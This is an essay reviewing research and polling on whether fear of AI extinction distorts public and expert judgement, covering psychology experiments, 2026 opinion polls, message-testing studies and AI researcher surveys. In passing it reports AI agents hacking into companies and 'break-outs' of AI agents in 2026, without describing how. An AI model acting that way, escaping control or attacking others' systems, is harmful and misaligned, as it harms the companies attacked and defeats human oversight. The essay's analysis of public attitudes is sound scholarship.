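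Participants also expected humanity to react less cheerfully than they would. In an earlier poll, a quarter of Americans expected people to panic. People may overestimate how frightened others would be, which would also make it easy to believe that others' worries about AI are irrational.

Microbes have no minds, so these results barely test Clint's theory, and Kwon and colleagues warn that people might react very differently to intelligent aliens. Their evidence about intelligent aliens is thin. They analysed two articles about a star whose odd dimming might have been due to a vast alien structure, and detected no difference in emotional tone from articles about Martian microbes or Earth-like planets. They also note that many Americans believe intelligent aliens have already visited Earth, yet social order has not broken down, but visitors who did no obvious harm are not very frightening.

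In a comparison that may be more relevant to AI, Kwon and colleagues had another 249 people read about a synthetic cell created in a laboratory in 2010. Negative words made up 2.0 per cent of their responses, four times the share among those who read about Mars, although positive words were still much more common. The difference in overall positivity between the groups was borderline statistically significant. If the difference is real, people may worry more about new life humans make than about new life they find, which would fit a concern about what scientists might do rather than a fear of the unfamiliar.

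People think of gods as having very powerful minds. In *Thinking about God increases acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making*, Karataş and Cutright (2023) reported eight experiments in which people were more willing to consider an AI's recommendations after thinking about God. The choices ranged from food and entertainment to investment funds and dental procedures. They proposed that thinking about God makes people feel small, which reminds them that humans make mistakes, so they rely less on human advice. They also tested whether people accept AI because it seems mysterious like God, and found no support for this.

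This effect may not be real, though if it is, it looks like evidence against a general fear of powerful minds. In *Does thinking about God increase acceptance of artificial intelligence in decision-making?* (2024), Moore, Schroeder and colleagues repeated the five online experiments, using procedures close to the originals, and found effects near zero. In their *Reply to Moore et al* (2024), Karataş and Cutright pointed to participants' existing attitudes towards AI and to how well they had followed the instruction to think about God. Moore and colleagues didn't repeat the other three experiments, so the question isn't fully settled. But there is currently no good reason to think that reminding people of God makes them friendlier to AI or more afraid of it.

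*In God We Trust In AI We Ask* (Zheng et al., 2026) proposes that religion may make people more open to moral advice from AI, partly because it encourages humility and sensitivity to agency. Critics of AI fears instead treat agency detection as a source of alarm. Grundke and colleagues' results don't clearly favour either idea. More religious German speakers found both versions of Ellix eerier, but among Americans religion made no detectable difference.

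Many people worship a being they believe is far more powerful than they are, and find comfort in it because they also believe it is good. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that power alone makes a non-human mind frightening. Clint could answer that his theory concerns minds whose motives are unknown, but it is sensible to worry about the unknown motives of a machine that could overpower you.

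### Charismatic threats

Many people first encountered the idea of a hostile superintelligence in films. Agar and Vilaça (2025), in *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, argue that this makes people worry about it too much. They borrow the term "charisma" from the sociologist Max Weber, who used it for a quality that makes some leaders seem to have superhuman powers, and extend it to threats. Their main example is Skynet, the AI in the *Terminator* films that becomes self-aware and launches nuclear missiles. They compare it to the Siberian tiger, which attracts far more public sympathy than the sandy blind mole-rat, though both are endangered.

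Agar and Vilaça say that too much worry about Skynet matters because people have what the psychologist Elke Weber calls a "finite pool of worry". Weber observed that nobody can attend to more than a small part of the information available to them. On this view, a person who starts to worry more about one danger will tend to worry less about another, unless they can worry more overall. Agar and Vilaça apply the idea to humanity as a whole, and fear that worry about Skynet reduces worry about climate change, which to people in rich countries can seem like little more than bad weather and bumpy flights.

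They then distinguish two kinds of reason why people's worry might change:

- An **intrinsic** cause is new evidence about the threat, such as a scientific report that climate change is doing damage faster than expected.
- An **extrinsic** cause is anything else, such as a film with good actors.

The television series *The Last of Us*, in which a fungus drives humanity towards extinction, is an extrinsic cause of worry about fungi. A careful study showing that a warmer climate had helped such fungi infect mice would be an intrinsic cause. Agar and Vilaça accept that ChatGPT gave people an intrinsic reason to worry somewhat more about superintelligence. They conjecture that part of the increase in worry had extrinsic causes, but they do not measure how much.

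They also acknowledge that they don't estimate how likely a hostile superintelligence is. Without an estimate, they can't show that people worry about it too much. They accept that extrinsic causes don't always mislead people, and discuss *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 film in which climate change suddenly brings on an ice age. Climate scientists don't take that scenario seriously, but the film may have raised concern about the climate to a more reasonable level. If so, a bad reason for worrying can still produce about the right amount of worry.

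Agar and Vilaça do give one reason to think Skynet is far-fetched. Systems like ChatGPT learn from text on the internet, which is very unlikely to contain America's nuclear launch codes. This was a fair point about chatbots, but an AI agent can search for information that was not in its training data. The agents that hacked into other companies in 2026 are an intrinsic reason for more worry, though they were a long way from launching missiles.

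A film could also make people worry too little, because someone who has seen killer robots only in films may dismiss the whole subject as fiction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for campaign and policy groups, say that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action on AI, and that concern rises when messages describe closer harms, such as losing a job. If superintelligence were as charismatic as Agar and Vilaça suggest, one might expect those warnings to have worked better. Researchers could test the conjecture more directly by asking the same people how worried they are before and after a popular film and a serious AI incident.

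### Does fear of extinction crowd out other worries?

Critics often complain that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI already does. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw headlines about present harms, such as biased decisions and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep them consistent.

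The headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in both experiments that used one. They also made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third could easily be due to chance, given the number of tests. If worry were a fixed quantity, concern about present harms should have fallen.

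One result pointed towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less if they happened. The difference was 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which just missed the usual threshold for significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third experiment, with 4,800 people, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction, well within the range expected by chance. Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

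Across all the groups in the third experiment, people thought AI's present harms were much more likely than catastrophe, but they rated the impact of the two as roughly equal. Someone terrified of extinction would presumably rate it as far worse than biased software. I see no sign in the ratings that participants were fixated on catastrophe, although a ten-point scale may have left too little room to express a difference in severity.

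The experiments test only part of the theory of a finite pool. Agar and Vilaça worry mainly that AI displaces concern about climate change, but Hoes and Gilardi's main analysis compares only harms from AI. Reading that AI might destroy humanity could make AI seem worse in every respect, so worries about different harms from AI might grow together even if they took attention away from something else. Hoes and Gilardi also measured opinions just after people had read a few headlines. Years of news coverage might have a different effect, and so might competition for a politician's time or a charity's budget.

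The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan used to make the distraction argument, but now thinks it was wrong about both individuals and politics. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* quotes him as saying "I was wrong about the distraction argument". He thinks that since President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, campaigners worried about catastrophe and those worried about present harms have often benefited from each other's efforts, though they have generally been unwilling to work together. A commenter on the same page pointed out that the experiments don't show whether concern about present harms distracts people from extinction, which might happen even if the reverse does not.

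### An evening at Harvard

Headlines are brief, and people might respond differently to an hour of argument. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. After Soares had talked for 13 minutes, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that AI systems trained on human writing might be better placed to understand human values. The audience then asked questions for another 13 minutes.

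*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports attendees' estimates of the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 people whose answers from before and after the event could be matched, the median estimate rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

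The median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 per cent and 60–80 per cent, and the researchers used the middle of each range, so a few people moving up one range can move the median by 20 points. The mean rose only from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

Newcomers changed their minds the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. This pattern fits people learning from the arguments, since the experts would have taken most of them into account already, but it also fits skilful persuasion, because newcomers have fewer objections ready. Kestin and Soares point out that people whose estimates rose also tended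 to become more confident, which they think is consistent with people updating their beliefs, but skilful persuasion can also make people more confident.

Agar and Vilaça's distinction doesn't quite fit this case because the speaker mostly offered arguments, which are neither a film nor new data. A person who hears a good argument for the first time has a new reason to change their mind, even if the argument is years old. The result therefore doesn't show that fear distorted anyone's judgement or that the new estimates were more accurate.

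The audience was also unusual. About 180 people had chosen to attend an event with an alarming title, and their median estimate was already 50 per cent before Soares spoke. Only about half of them are in the matched sample. Some may have felt pressure to agree with Soares, though their answers were anonymous. Soares also co-wrote the study.

There was no control group, so nobody knows how the answers would have changed if the same people had heard a different speaker, or had answered the questions twice without hearing anyone. A better experiment would randomly assign people to hear either Soares or an equally able sceptic, and then have everyone hear the other. If people's final estimates depended heavily on who spoke last, they would be responding more to the speaker than to the evidence.

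## What does the public fear, and how does that bear on its views about controlling AI?

By September 2026, the debate about AI and human extinction had spread beyond people who chose to attend talks like Nate Soares's at Harvard. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes an online panic that month, after Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, announced his resignation and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the odds of human extinction, often at 10 or 20 per cent. Four national polls came out over the next few weeks.

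### Four polls in one month

Public First conducted the first poll for Politico, questioning 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September, with a margin of error of 2.2 points. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 per cent called the risk significant and 26 per cent called it moderate. Given two views of what should happen next, 48 per cent said that AI was already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 per cent wanted it to continue for its benefits.

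On 18 September, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, although another worry about the models was more common. Most wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, 73 per cent of adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (38 per cent very concerned and 35 per cent somewhat concerned). Ninety-one per cent thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, and 86 per cent supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. Only 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, while 47 per cent preferred a slowdown.

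*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September survey by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research (AP-NORC). Sixty-four per cent of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control.

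The 17 per cent who answered "almost certain" look like the best evidence in these polls that some people overestimate the danger. If they meant that AI almost certainly will destroy humanity, they think it much more likely than Scott Alexander does, and Steven Pinker already considers Alexander's estimate too high. But they may have meant only that AI *could* destroy humanity, and some may have picked the strongest answer to show how strongly they disapprove of AI. A pollster could find out by asking for a probability, and then checking whether the same people act on it, for example by asking if they are still saving for retirement.

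### Did a year of incidents raise the alarm?

One sign of distorted judgement is an opinion that does not change with the evidence. The AI break-outs and hacking between May and July 2026 provided plenty of evidence, yet opinion about the pace of AI seems to have changed little. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) put the share who say so at 63 per cent in February. A YouGov poll (2026) put it at 71 per cent in May, and AP-NORC put it at 64 per cent in September.

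These numbers are not strictly comparable. In Pew's survey, 16 per cent said they were not sure, whereas AP-NORC's three answers account for nearly everybody, so some people who would have told Pew they were unsure presumably gave AP-NORC a different answer. Quinnipiac allows a cleaner comparison because it asked the same question in March and September. In September, 53 per cent expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34 per cent expected the opposite. Both figures had changed little since March.

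People may have already made up their minds, or the incidents may only have confirmed what they expected. The break-outs may also have raised fears of a catastrophe that these questions missed, since someone can be alarmed by an escaped AI agent and still expect AI to make their own daily life easier.

Party loyalty may have mattered more than the incidents. In a YouGov poll around the start of June, 71 per cent of Democrats and 66 per cent of Republicans said AI was advancing too quickly. In AP-NORC's September survey, about three-quarters of Democrats but only about half of Republicans said so. Between the two polls, President Trump spoke against slowing AI down. Different wording could explain part of the change, but if Republicans did become calmer during a summer of bad news about AI, an inherited fear of powerful minds wouldn't explain it.

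A longer series of surveys shows that the public's sense of threat can rise. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports the first three rounds of the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of American adults. In late 2021, 1,232 people took part, and a new sample of 1,169 answered the same questions in spring 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT. A supplementary survey of 1,099 people followed that summer. People felt more threatened by AI in 2023 than in 2021, but they were also more concerned about AIs' welfare. Seventy-one per cent agreed that sentient AIs would deserve respect. As in the first experiment with Corion, this doesn't look like othering.

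In the same surveys, 63 per cent supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI. If fear of superior power drove the demand for bans, we would expect more support for banning AI smarter than humans. But the gap is small, and people might want to ban sentient AI for several reasons, including that it could suffer.

### Machines, misuse and jobs

Quinnipiac also asked people which concerned them more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents doing so. Fifty-two per cent chose humans and 33 per cent chose AI agents. Respondents compared the two dangers without rating how large either seemed, so someone could be terrified of both. Still, if fear of unfamiliar minds dominated people's thinking about AI, we would expect more people to choose AI agents than humans.

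This result is compatible with Edward Clint's theory, though it may seem to contradict it. If AI frightens people because it resembles a formidable stranger, real people with formidable tools should frighten them at least as much. But the theory would also fit a poll in which people feared machines most, so this poll isn't evidence for it. A simpler explanation is that everyone has seen people misuse technology, while few have met an AI agent with plans of its own.

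The concern about jobs is harder to explain by a fear of powerful agents. AP-NORC found that people were about as likely to give high priority to protecting workers as to keeping AI under human control. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that most also attached high importance to limiting environmental harm and to economic growth, about half to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. Respondents could call everything important, so the ratings of about 80 per cent for both protecting workers and controlling AI may hide a difference in how much people care. Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that when voters had to choose between the two worries, they leaned towards economic disruption over AI falling out of human control.

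Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota interviewed for the Fortune story, brought up *Terminator* and said that people relate to it, but his chief concern was a motorway full of self-driving trucks and the loss of his own job. His priorities might somewhat reassure Nicholas Agar and Murilo Vilaça, who worry that Skynet is too charismatic.

The rankings count against one version of the claim that fear distorts judgement, in which a frightening agent draws attention away from duller harms. They don't prove that the public's fear of AI agents is proportionate to the risk. A person can rank job losses first and rogue machines third, and still think rogue machines are ten times more likely than they are.

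### Is distrust of companies the same fear?

Companies and governments are powerful entities too, and Americans are wary of both. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45 per cent had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29 per cent did not have much. An earlier poll, CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, found scepticism about the government across age groups and education levels. A critic could widen the claim to include fear of anything strong enough to push people around, whether a machine, a corporation or a state.

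If that were so, people should hesitate to strengthen any of these. Yet the guardrails that 91 per cent wanted would give the government more power over AI. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, respondents favoured international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific bodies over the companies building such AI to decide how it develops. People seem to object to who holds the power and what they might do with it. The doubts in the CBS poll were also about whether the government would act, and someone who fears a strong state would be unlikely to worry about that.

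The distrust is also selective. About half of the people in Politico's poll thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26 per cent thought the warnings were marketing. If Politico and Quinnipiac polled similar populations, at least a quarter or so of Americans must have little or no trust in these leaders without dismissing their warnings as insincere or a sales pitch.

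In Britain, political opponents share a dislike of concentrated power. *UK Compass*, a study of voters' views on AI, tested several ways of presenting regulation. Only the promise to rein in the power of technology billionaires appealed to supporters of both the left-wing Greens and Reform, a party of the populist right. That comes closer to a fear of powerful entities than anything in the American polls. But a billionaire's motives are fairly well known, and there are old and respectable reasons for not letting a few people decide for everyone else. To test whether the feeling distorts judgement, an experimenter might describe two companies with the same safety record, plans and technology, and see whether people predict more accidents at the richer one.

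### Worry and the wish for control

People who see more danger in AI generally want more done about it. Pauketat and colleagues found this pattern in support for bans, but the link between perceived danger and wanting action was unreliable in Fox-Glassman and Weber's survey of older hazards. Such a correlation does not by itself show that fear drives people's policy views or that those views are biased.

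Sound judgement would produce a correlation between people's estimates of the danger from AI and their support for controlling it. Suppose everyone reasons perfectly and supports a costly safety rule whenever they put the chance of disaster above 5 per cent. They will still disagree about the chance, and those with higher estimates will be more likely to support the rule. The correlation also can't show that the estimates are too high. If everyone in a survey doubled their estimate of the danger and changed no other answer, the correlation would stay the same.

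People's worry about AI also need not come before their support for controlling it. Someone who already wants to regulate big business may report more worry about AI because it suits their politics. Distrust of AI companies could lead a person both to expect accidents and to want inspectors.

The polls show that many people want AI under control without being very afraid of it. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 27 per cent of respondents were not concerned about human survival or gave no answer, while only 9 per cent did not call guardrails important. Even if all of that 9 per cent were among the 27 per cent, two-thirds of the people who did not report concern about survival still thought guardrails important. They may have been thinking of fraud, jobs or their children.

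People also want a human in charge of tasks where nobody fears an AI takeover. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked people how they would want medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than a person. Eighty-one per cent preferred to rely on AI and a human together, 14 per cent on a human alone and 3 per cent on AI alone. Some of this preference may come from misplaced faith in human doctors, who can make the result worse by overruling a more accurate AI. Fear of a powerful agent can hardly explain it, because a program that reads scans isn't trying to gain power over anyone.

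Some people want less control over AI than their stated fears would suggest. In Politico's poll, 63 per cent of adults saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, but only 48 per cent favoured a pause. At least 15 per cent therefore saw such a risk and did not favour a pause. They may think a pause would fail, or that China would carry on regardless. Whatever their reason, they are weak evidence that fear makes people too eager for control.

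### Seeing danger and arming it anyway

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) analyses an online survey that the polling firm Ipsos carried out in January 2026. It covered 9,000 people, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from satellite image analysis to a defence system that finds and destroys enemy units without human intervention.

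The researchers measured perceived risk with four statements about unemployment, loss of control over people's lives, manipulation of voters and existential threats to humanity. Another four measured perceived benefits. Before collecting the data, they predicted that people who saw more risk in AI would be less willing to let armies use it.

They found the reverse. Among people with the same views on the other matters in the survey, such as AI's benefits and the use of force, each extra point of perceived risk on a seven-point scale went with 0.10 points *more* support for military AI. The 95 per cent interval ran from 0.08 to 0.12, so chance is an unlikely explanation, but the effect is small. A person at the top of the risk scale would typically be only 0.6 points more supportive than one at the bottom. Support rose far more with perceived benefits, by 0.45 points for each point, and also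 rose more with a hawkish attitude to military force, by 0.17.

The table puts three of the opinions on a common scale, on which a number further from zero means a closer link with support.

| Opinion | Link with support for all six uses | Link with support for the fully autonomous system |
|---|---|---|
| AI benefits society | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| AI poses risks to society | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| Lethal autonomous weapons are wrong in principle | −0.02 | −0.17 |

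The fully autonomous system was the least popular use in every country, so people do care about human control over killing. But even for this use, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more supportive. Opponents mostly thought such weapons were wrong in principle or saw little benefit in AI. Jungherr and colleagues had not planned this last analysis. The system they described was also defensive, and people might have responded differently to a robot sent out to hunt humans.

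They suggest two explanations. Some people may think AI is dangerous because it is powerful, and conclude that their own army should have it before an enemy does. Or a high risk score may just mean that a person considers AI important, for good and ill. The survey took place at a single time, so it can't distinguish between these explanations. Another possibility is that some people give high ratings to almost anything. That would fit another result that went against prediction, which is that people with more confidence in the international order also supported military AI more. A habit of giving high ratings could have inflated several answers at once.

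If the first explanation is right, fear of a powerful rival can make people want more of the dangerous technology, and citizens whose government frightened them about AI might call for an arms race. But a person can consistently want an army to have AI and want strict rules for the companies that make it, so the result is little evidence of how people view regulation at home. The result also doesn't mainly concern fear of superintelligence, since two of the four risk statements were about unemployment and election campaigns.

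### Frightening people on purpose

Testing whether fear changes what people want requires an experiment that varies how afraid they are. Johanna's *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?* describes one such attempt, made for a master's degree at Oxford. The study randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups each read a different version of an article explaining that future AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or by getting out of control. One version covered only the dangers, one described promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The control group read no such article.

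The frightening article raised perceived risk the most. Nine per cent of its readers called the existential risk from AI extremely high, compared with 2 per cent of the control group, and the share who called it extremely low was a third of the control group's. The article also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. People were more likely to support the pause if they felt more fear while reading, and less likely if they felt more hope.

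By contrast, all three articles increased support for having a federal agency regulate AI, as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines. The differences among their effects were too small to rule out chance, but on average the hopeful article raised support slightly more than the frightening one. Its readers were more inclined to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible.

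So fear can increase support for a drastic measure, but for ordinary regulation, persuading people that the rules will do some good helps at least as much as fear does. This gives some support to the critics' worry about control, since they expect frightened people to want measures like a pause. But the articles differed in information as well as tone, and a reader who learns only about dangers has more reason to want a pause than one who also learns about promising safety work. A fairer test would give everyone the same facts and change only the tone. A commenter also pointed out that there was only one article of each kind, so some other feature of the text might be responsible. Johanna warns that the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and asks readers to treat the results with caution. Describing Corion as autonomous had also made AI seem more harmful, but had not detectably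 increased support for bans.

### The study behind Andrew Ng's letter

In spring 2026 the AI researcher and entrepreneur Andrew Ng accused campaigners of looking for the fears that would most alarm the public. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public* (Ng, 2026) describes a large study in which "a UK group" tested which messages alarm people about AI. By his account, warnings of human extinction largely failed, messages about warfare and the environment did better, and messages about job losses and harm to children also moved people to act. Ng fears that such campaigns will lead to bad laws, as he thinks exaggerated fear of nuclear power did.

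Ng didn't name the group, but the description best fits Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements. Its funding proposal on Manifund, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, was to test messages about harms including job losses, warfare, surveillance and existential risk. The stated aim was to give campaigners evidence they could use, so Ng was right about the purpose, though the group wrote of turning existing concern into action rather than inventing new worries.

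*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder who wants stronger safeguards, reports a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults in March 2026. The trial measured their willingness to act after reading about one of several harms from AI. Environmental harm scored 100 on the index, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. The top score of exactly 100 suggests that the harms were scored relative to each other, in which case 14 is not the percentage of readers who were moved. By the end, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

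Ng's remark about children fits a different study better. Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, while existential risk came last in every demographic group. Ng may have conflated the two studies. Their findings on extinction agree, and neither study comes from people with an interest in playing down that risk.

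This is evidence against the idea that warnings about superintelligence exploit an especially sensitive ancient fear. If they did, they should be among the most persuasive messages, and warnings about data centres' water use should be among the least. In the British trial, anger was also the only emotion that predicted action, while fear did not. People are usually angry at someone, and it is easier to be angry at a company that is draining the local reservoir than at a machine nobody has built.

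But the trial measured willingness to act, and people can believe in a danger without thinking that a petition will help. Ng wrote that the extinction argument had been beaten back. Half a year later, 73 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac they were concerned about extinction. The trial and the poll covered different countries and asked different questions, but the most likely explanation is that many people worry about extinction and have little idea what to do about it. The trial also took place before the break-outs at OpenAI and the panic in September, so a repeat might not rank extinction last.

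## Do experts' estimates show signs of the same bias?

AI researchers know how AI systems work, so an old fear of unfamiliar minds should affect them less than it affects people who know AI mainly from films. Many of them are still worried. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports AI Impacts' October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. The median respondent put the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 5 per cent. The mean was higher, at 16 per cent, because a minority gave very high answers.

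Few AI researchers seem to imagine AI trying to seize power. Grace and colleagues listed eleven traits and asked researchers how likely it was that at least some of the most advanced systems of 2043 would have each. Seeking power was the only trait to which the median respondent gave less than an even chance. More than half said that people's concerns about future AI come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding the research. The researchers therefore share some of the critics' suspicion of AI fears, yet between 41 and 51 per cent of them, depending on the question, put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10 per cent or more.

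Nobody can yet check these estimates against what happens, but one can check whether they are consistent with each other.

### A part that seems likelier than the whole

Each respondent answered one of three questions about extinction or similar disempowerment, chosen at random.

| Cause in the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
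| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

Losing control of an AI is only one way in which advances in AI could end humanity. Someone might also use an obedient AI to design a plague. If A is extinction caused by AI advances, and B is that the cause was people's inability to control the AI, consistent estimates must obey the rule

P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

The median for A and B together was nevertheless 10 per cent, twice the median of 5 per cent for A, and the 2022 survey had the same two medians.

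This looks like a conjunction error, but we can't show that any respondent made one, because no respondent saw more than one of the questions. If Ana answers 5 per cent to the broad question and Ben answers 10 per cent to the narrow one, neither has contradicted themselves, since Ben might have answered 20 per cent to the broad question.

One group could also have included more pessimistic people by chance, though it probably didn't. Given how widely the answers were spread, a gap of 3.2 points between the two means would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred such surveys. So at least some respondents would probably have given the narrow question a higher number than the broad one. The medians exaggerate the gap, because people favour round numbers like 5 and 10, and a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other.

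The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made the conjunction error famous, found the same pattern among professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would break off relations, and gave higher figures on average. The invasion provides a reason for the break, which makes the break easier to imagine. Mentioning "inability to control" may likewise make extinction easier to imagine. That would be faulty reasoning, but forecasters reasoned the same way about diplomacy, so the fault isn't specific to judgements about strange minds.

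This difference could also arise without bias, because some respondents may have read the narrow question as asking how likely extinction would be *if* people couldn't control advanced AI. On that reading, someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control, and a 50 per cent chance that this would cause extinction, could consistently answer 50 per cent to the narrow question and 5 per cent to the broad one.

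Asking the same people to estimate both the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI and the chance of one from any cause would help show whether they have this bias. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a survey that came close to this. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel of AI experts about a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median estimate of the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 10 per cent for one caused by AI and 15 per cent for one from any cause. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because it includes catastrophes caused by AI.

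### What a change of wording can do

Forecasts of dates, which are less frightening than forecasts of extinction, depend on the wording even more. Grace and colleagues asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 per cent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations, although an occupation is little more than a set of tasks. The form of the question also mattered, since people asked to name the year in which tasks would reach a 50 per cent chance gave dates about 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for fixed years implied about 34. Since experts are this inconsistent about dates, their inconsistency about extinction is poor evidence that fear distorts their estimates.

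Nearly all the respondents also divided 100 per cent among five possible effects of human-level AI, from extremely good to extremely bad. The mean for extremely bad outcomes, with extinction as the example, was 9 per cent. A category that includes extinction should be at least as likely as extinction, but the means for the extinction questions were between 14 and 19 per cent. The median was still 5 per cent, so having to leave room for good outcomes seems to have lowered the highest estimates.

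A much larger effect appeared among the public, in a survey connected with the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting contest that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. The 912 college graduates surveyed gave a median probability of 2 per cent that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. In a follow-up, respondents from the same sample first saw the odds of other events, such as dying from lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million), and then gave their estimates by filling in the missing number in "1 in X". The median for extinction by AI was then 1 in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower.

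Many people may write "2 per cent" simply to mean "very unlikely", because percentages in daily life rarely go below 1. It is equally possible that the examples of rare events lowered the second answer. The researchers changed the format and the examples together, so nobody can tell which mattered more. Neither answer deserves much trust, and the second implies that AI is only a third as likely to cause extinction as a given baby is to become president. But if a settled dread of AI had produced the first answer, the second would probably not have been so much lower.

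The tournament's experts did not answer in this form. Grace and colleagues concede that AI researchers might show a similar effect to some degree, though they think technical training may reduce it. They add that respondents who had thought more about the risk gave higher numbers, and so seem unlikely to give radically lower ones after seeing some examples. That is a reasonable guess, but asking researchers for odds would be an easy way to test it.

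Researchers may also use these numbers loosely. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) quotes the complaint that people who offer such figures are "just giving you their gut feeling". Axios reports elsewhere that 10 per cent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty inside an AI lab, whereas outsiders hear it as they would a warning from Boeing's head of safety that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe.

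Experts' estimates of the total risk seem to be higher when they are asked about dangers one at a time. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a study from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated 24 separate risks. If the world carried on as usual, they gave 18 of the risks a more than 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. If those 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be above 85 per cent. Median answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel imply a chance of only about 15 per cent that a single AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage by 2031, even though 50 deaths is a far lower threshold than a million.

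The figures conflict less than they appear to, because the two studies had different experts and the 24 risks overlap and include gradual harms such as unemployment. Still, a list can inflate an estimate considerably, so the 18 risks may overstate how worried experts are.

### Who answers, and what they worry about most

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to answer, the estimates would be too high even if fear distorted no respondent's judgement. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that some AI researchers suspected the survey was biased towards alarm. They pointed out that AI Impacts gets part of its money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and whose members are often worried about AI.

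AI Impacts tried to prevent this by describing the survey vaguely in its invitations and offering a reward. In the journal version of the study, Korzekwa and colleagues report that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates. This makes bias from factors such as where people work less likely, but it can't show whether worried researchers were as willing to reply as calm ones. The error could also run the other way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what their field can achieve.

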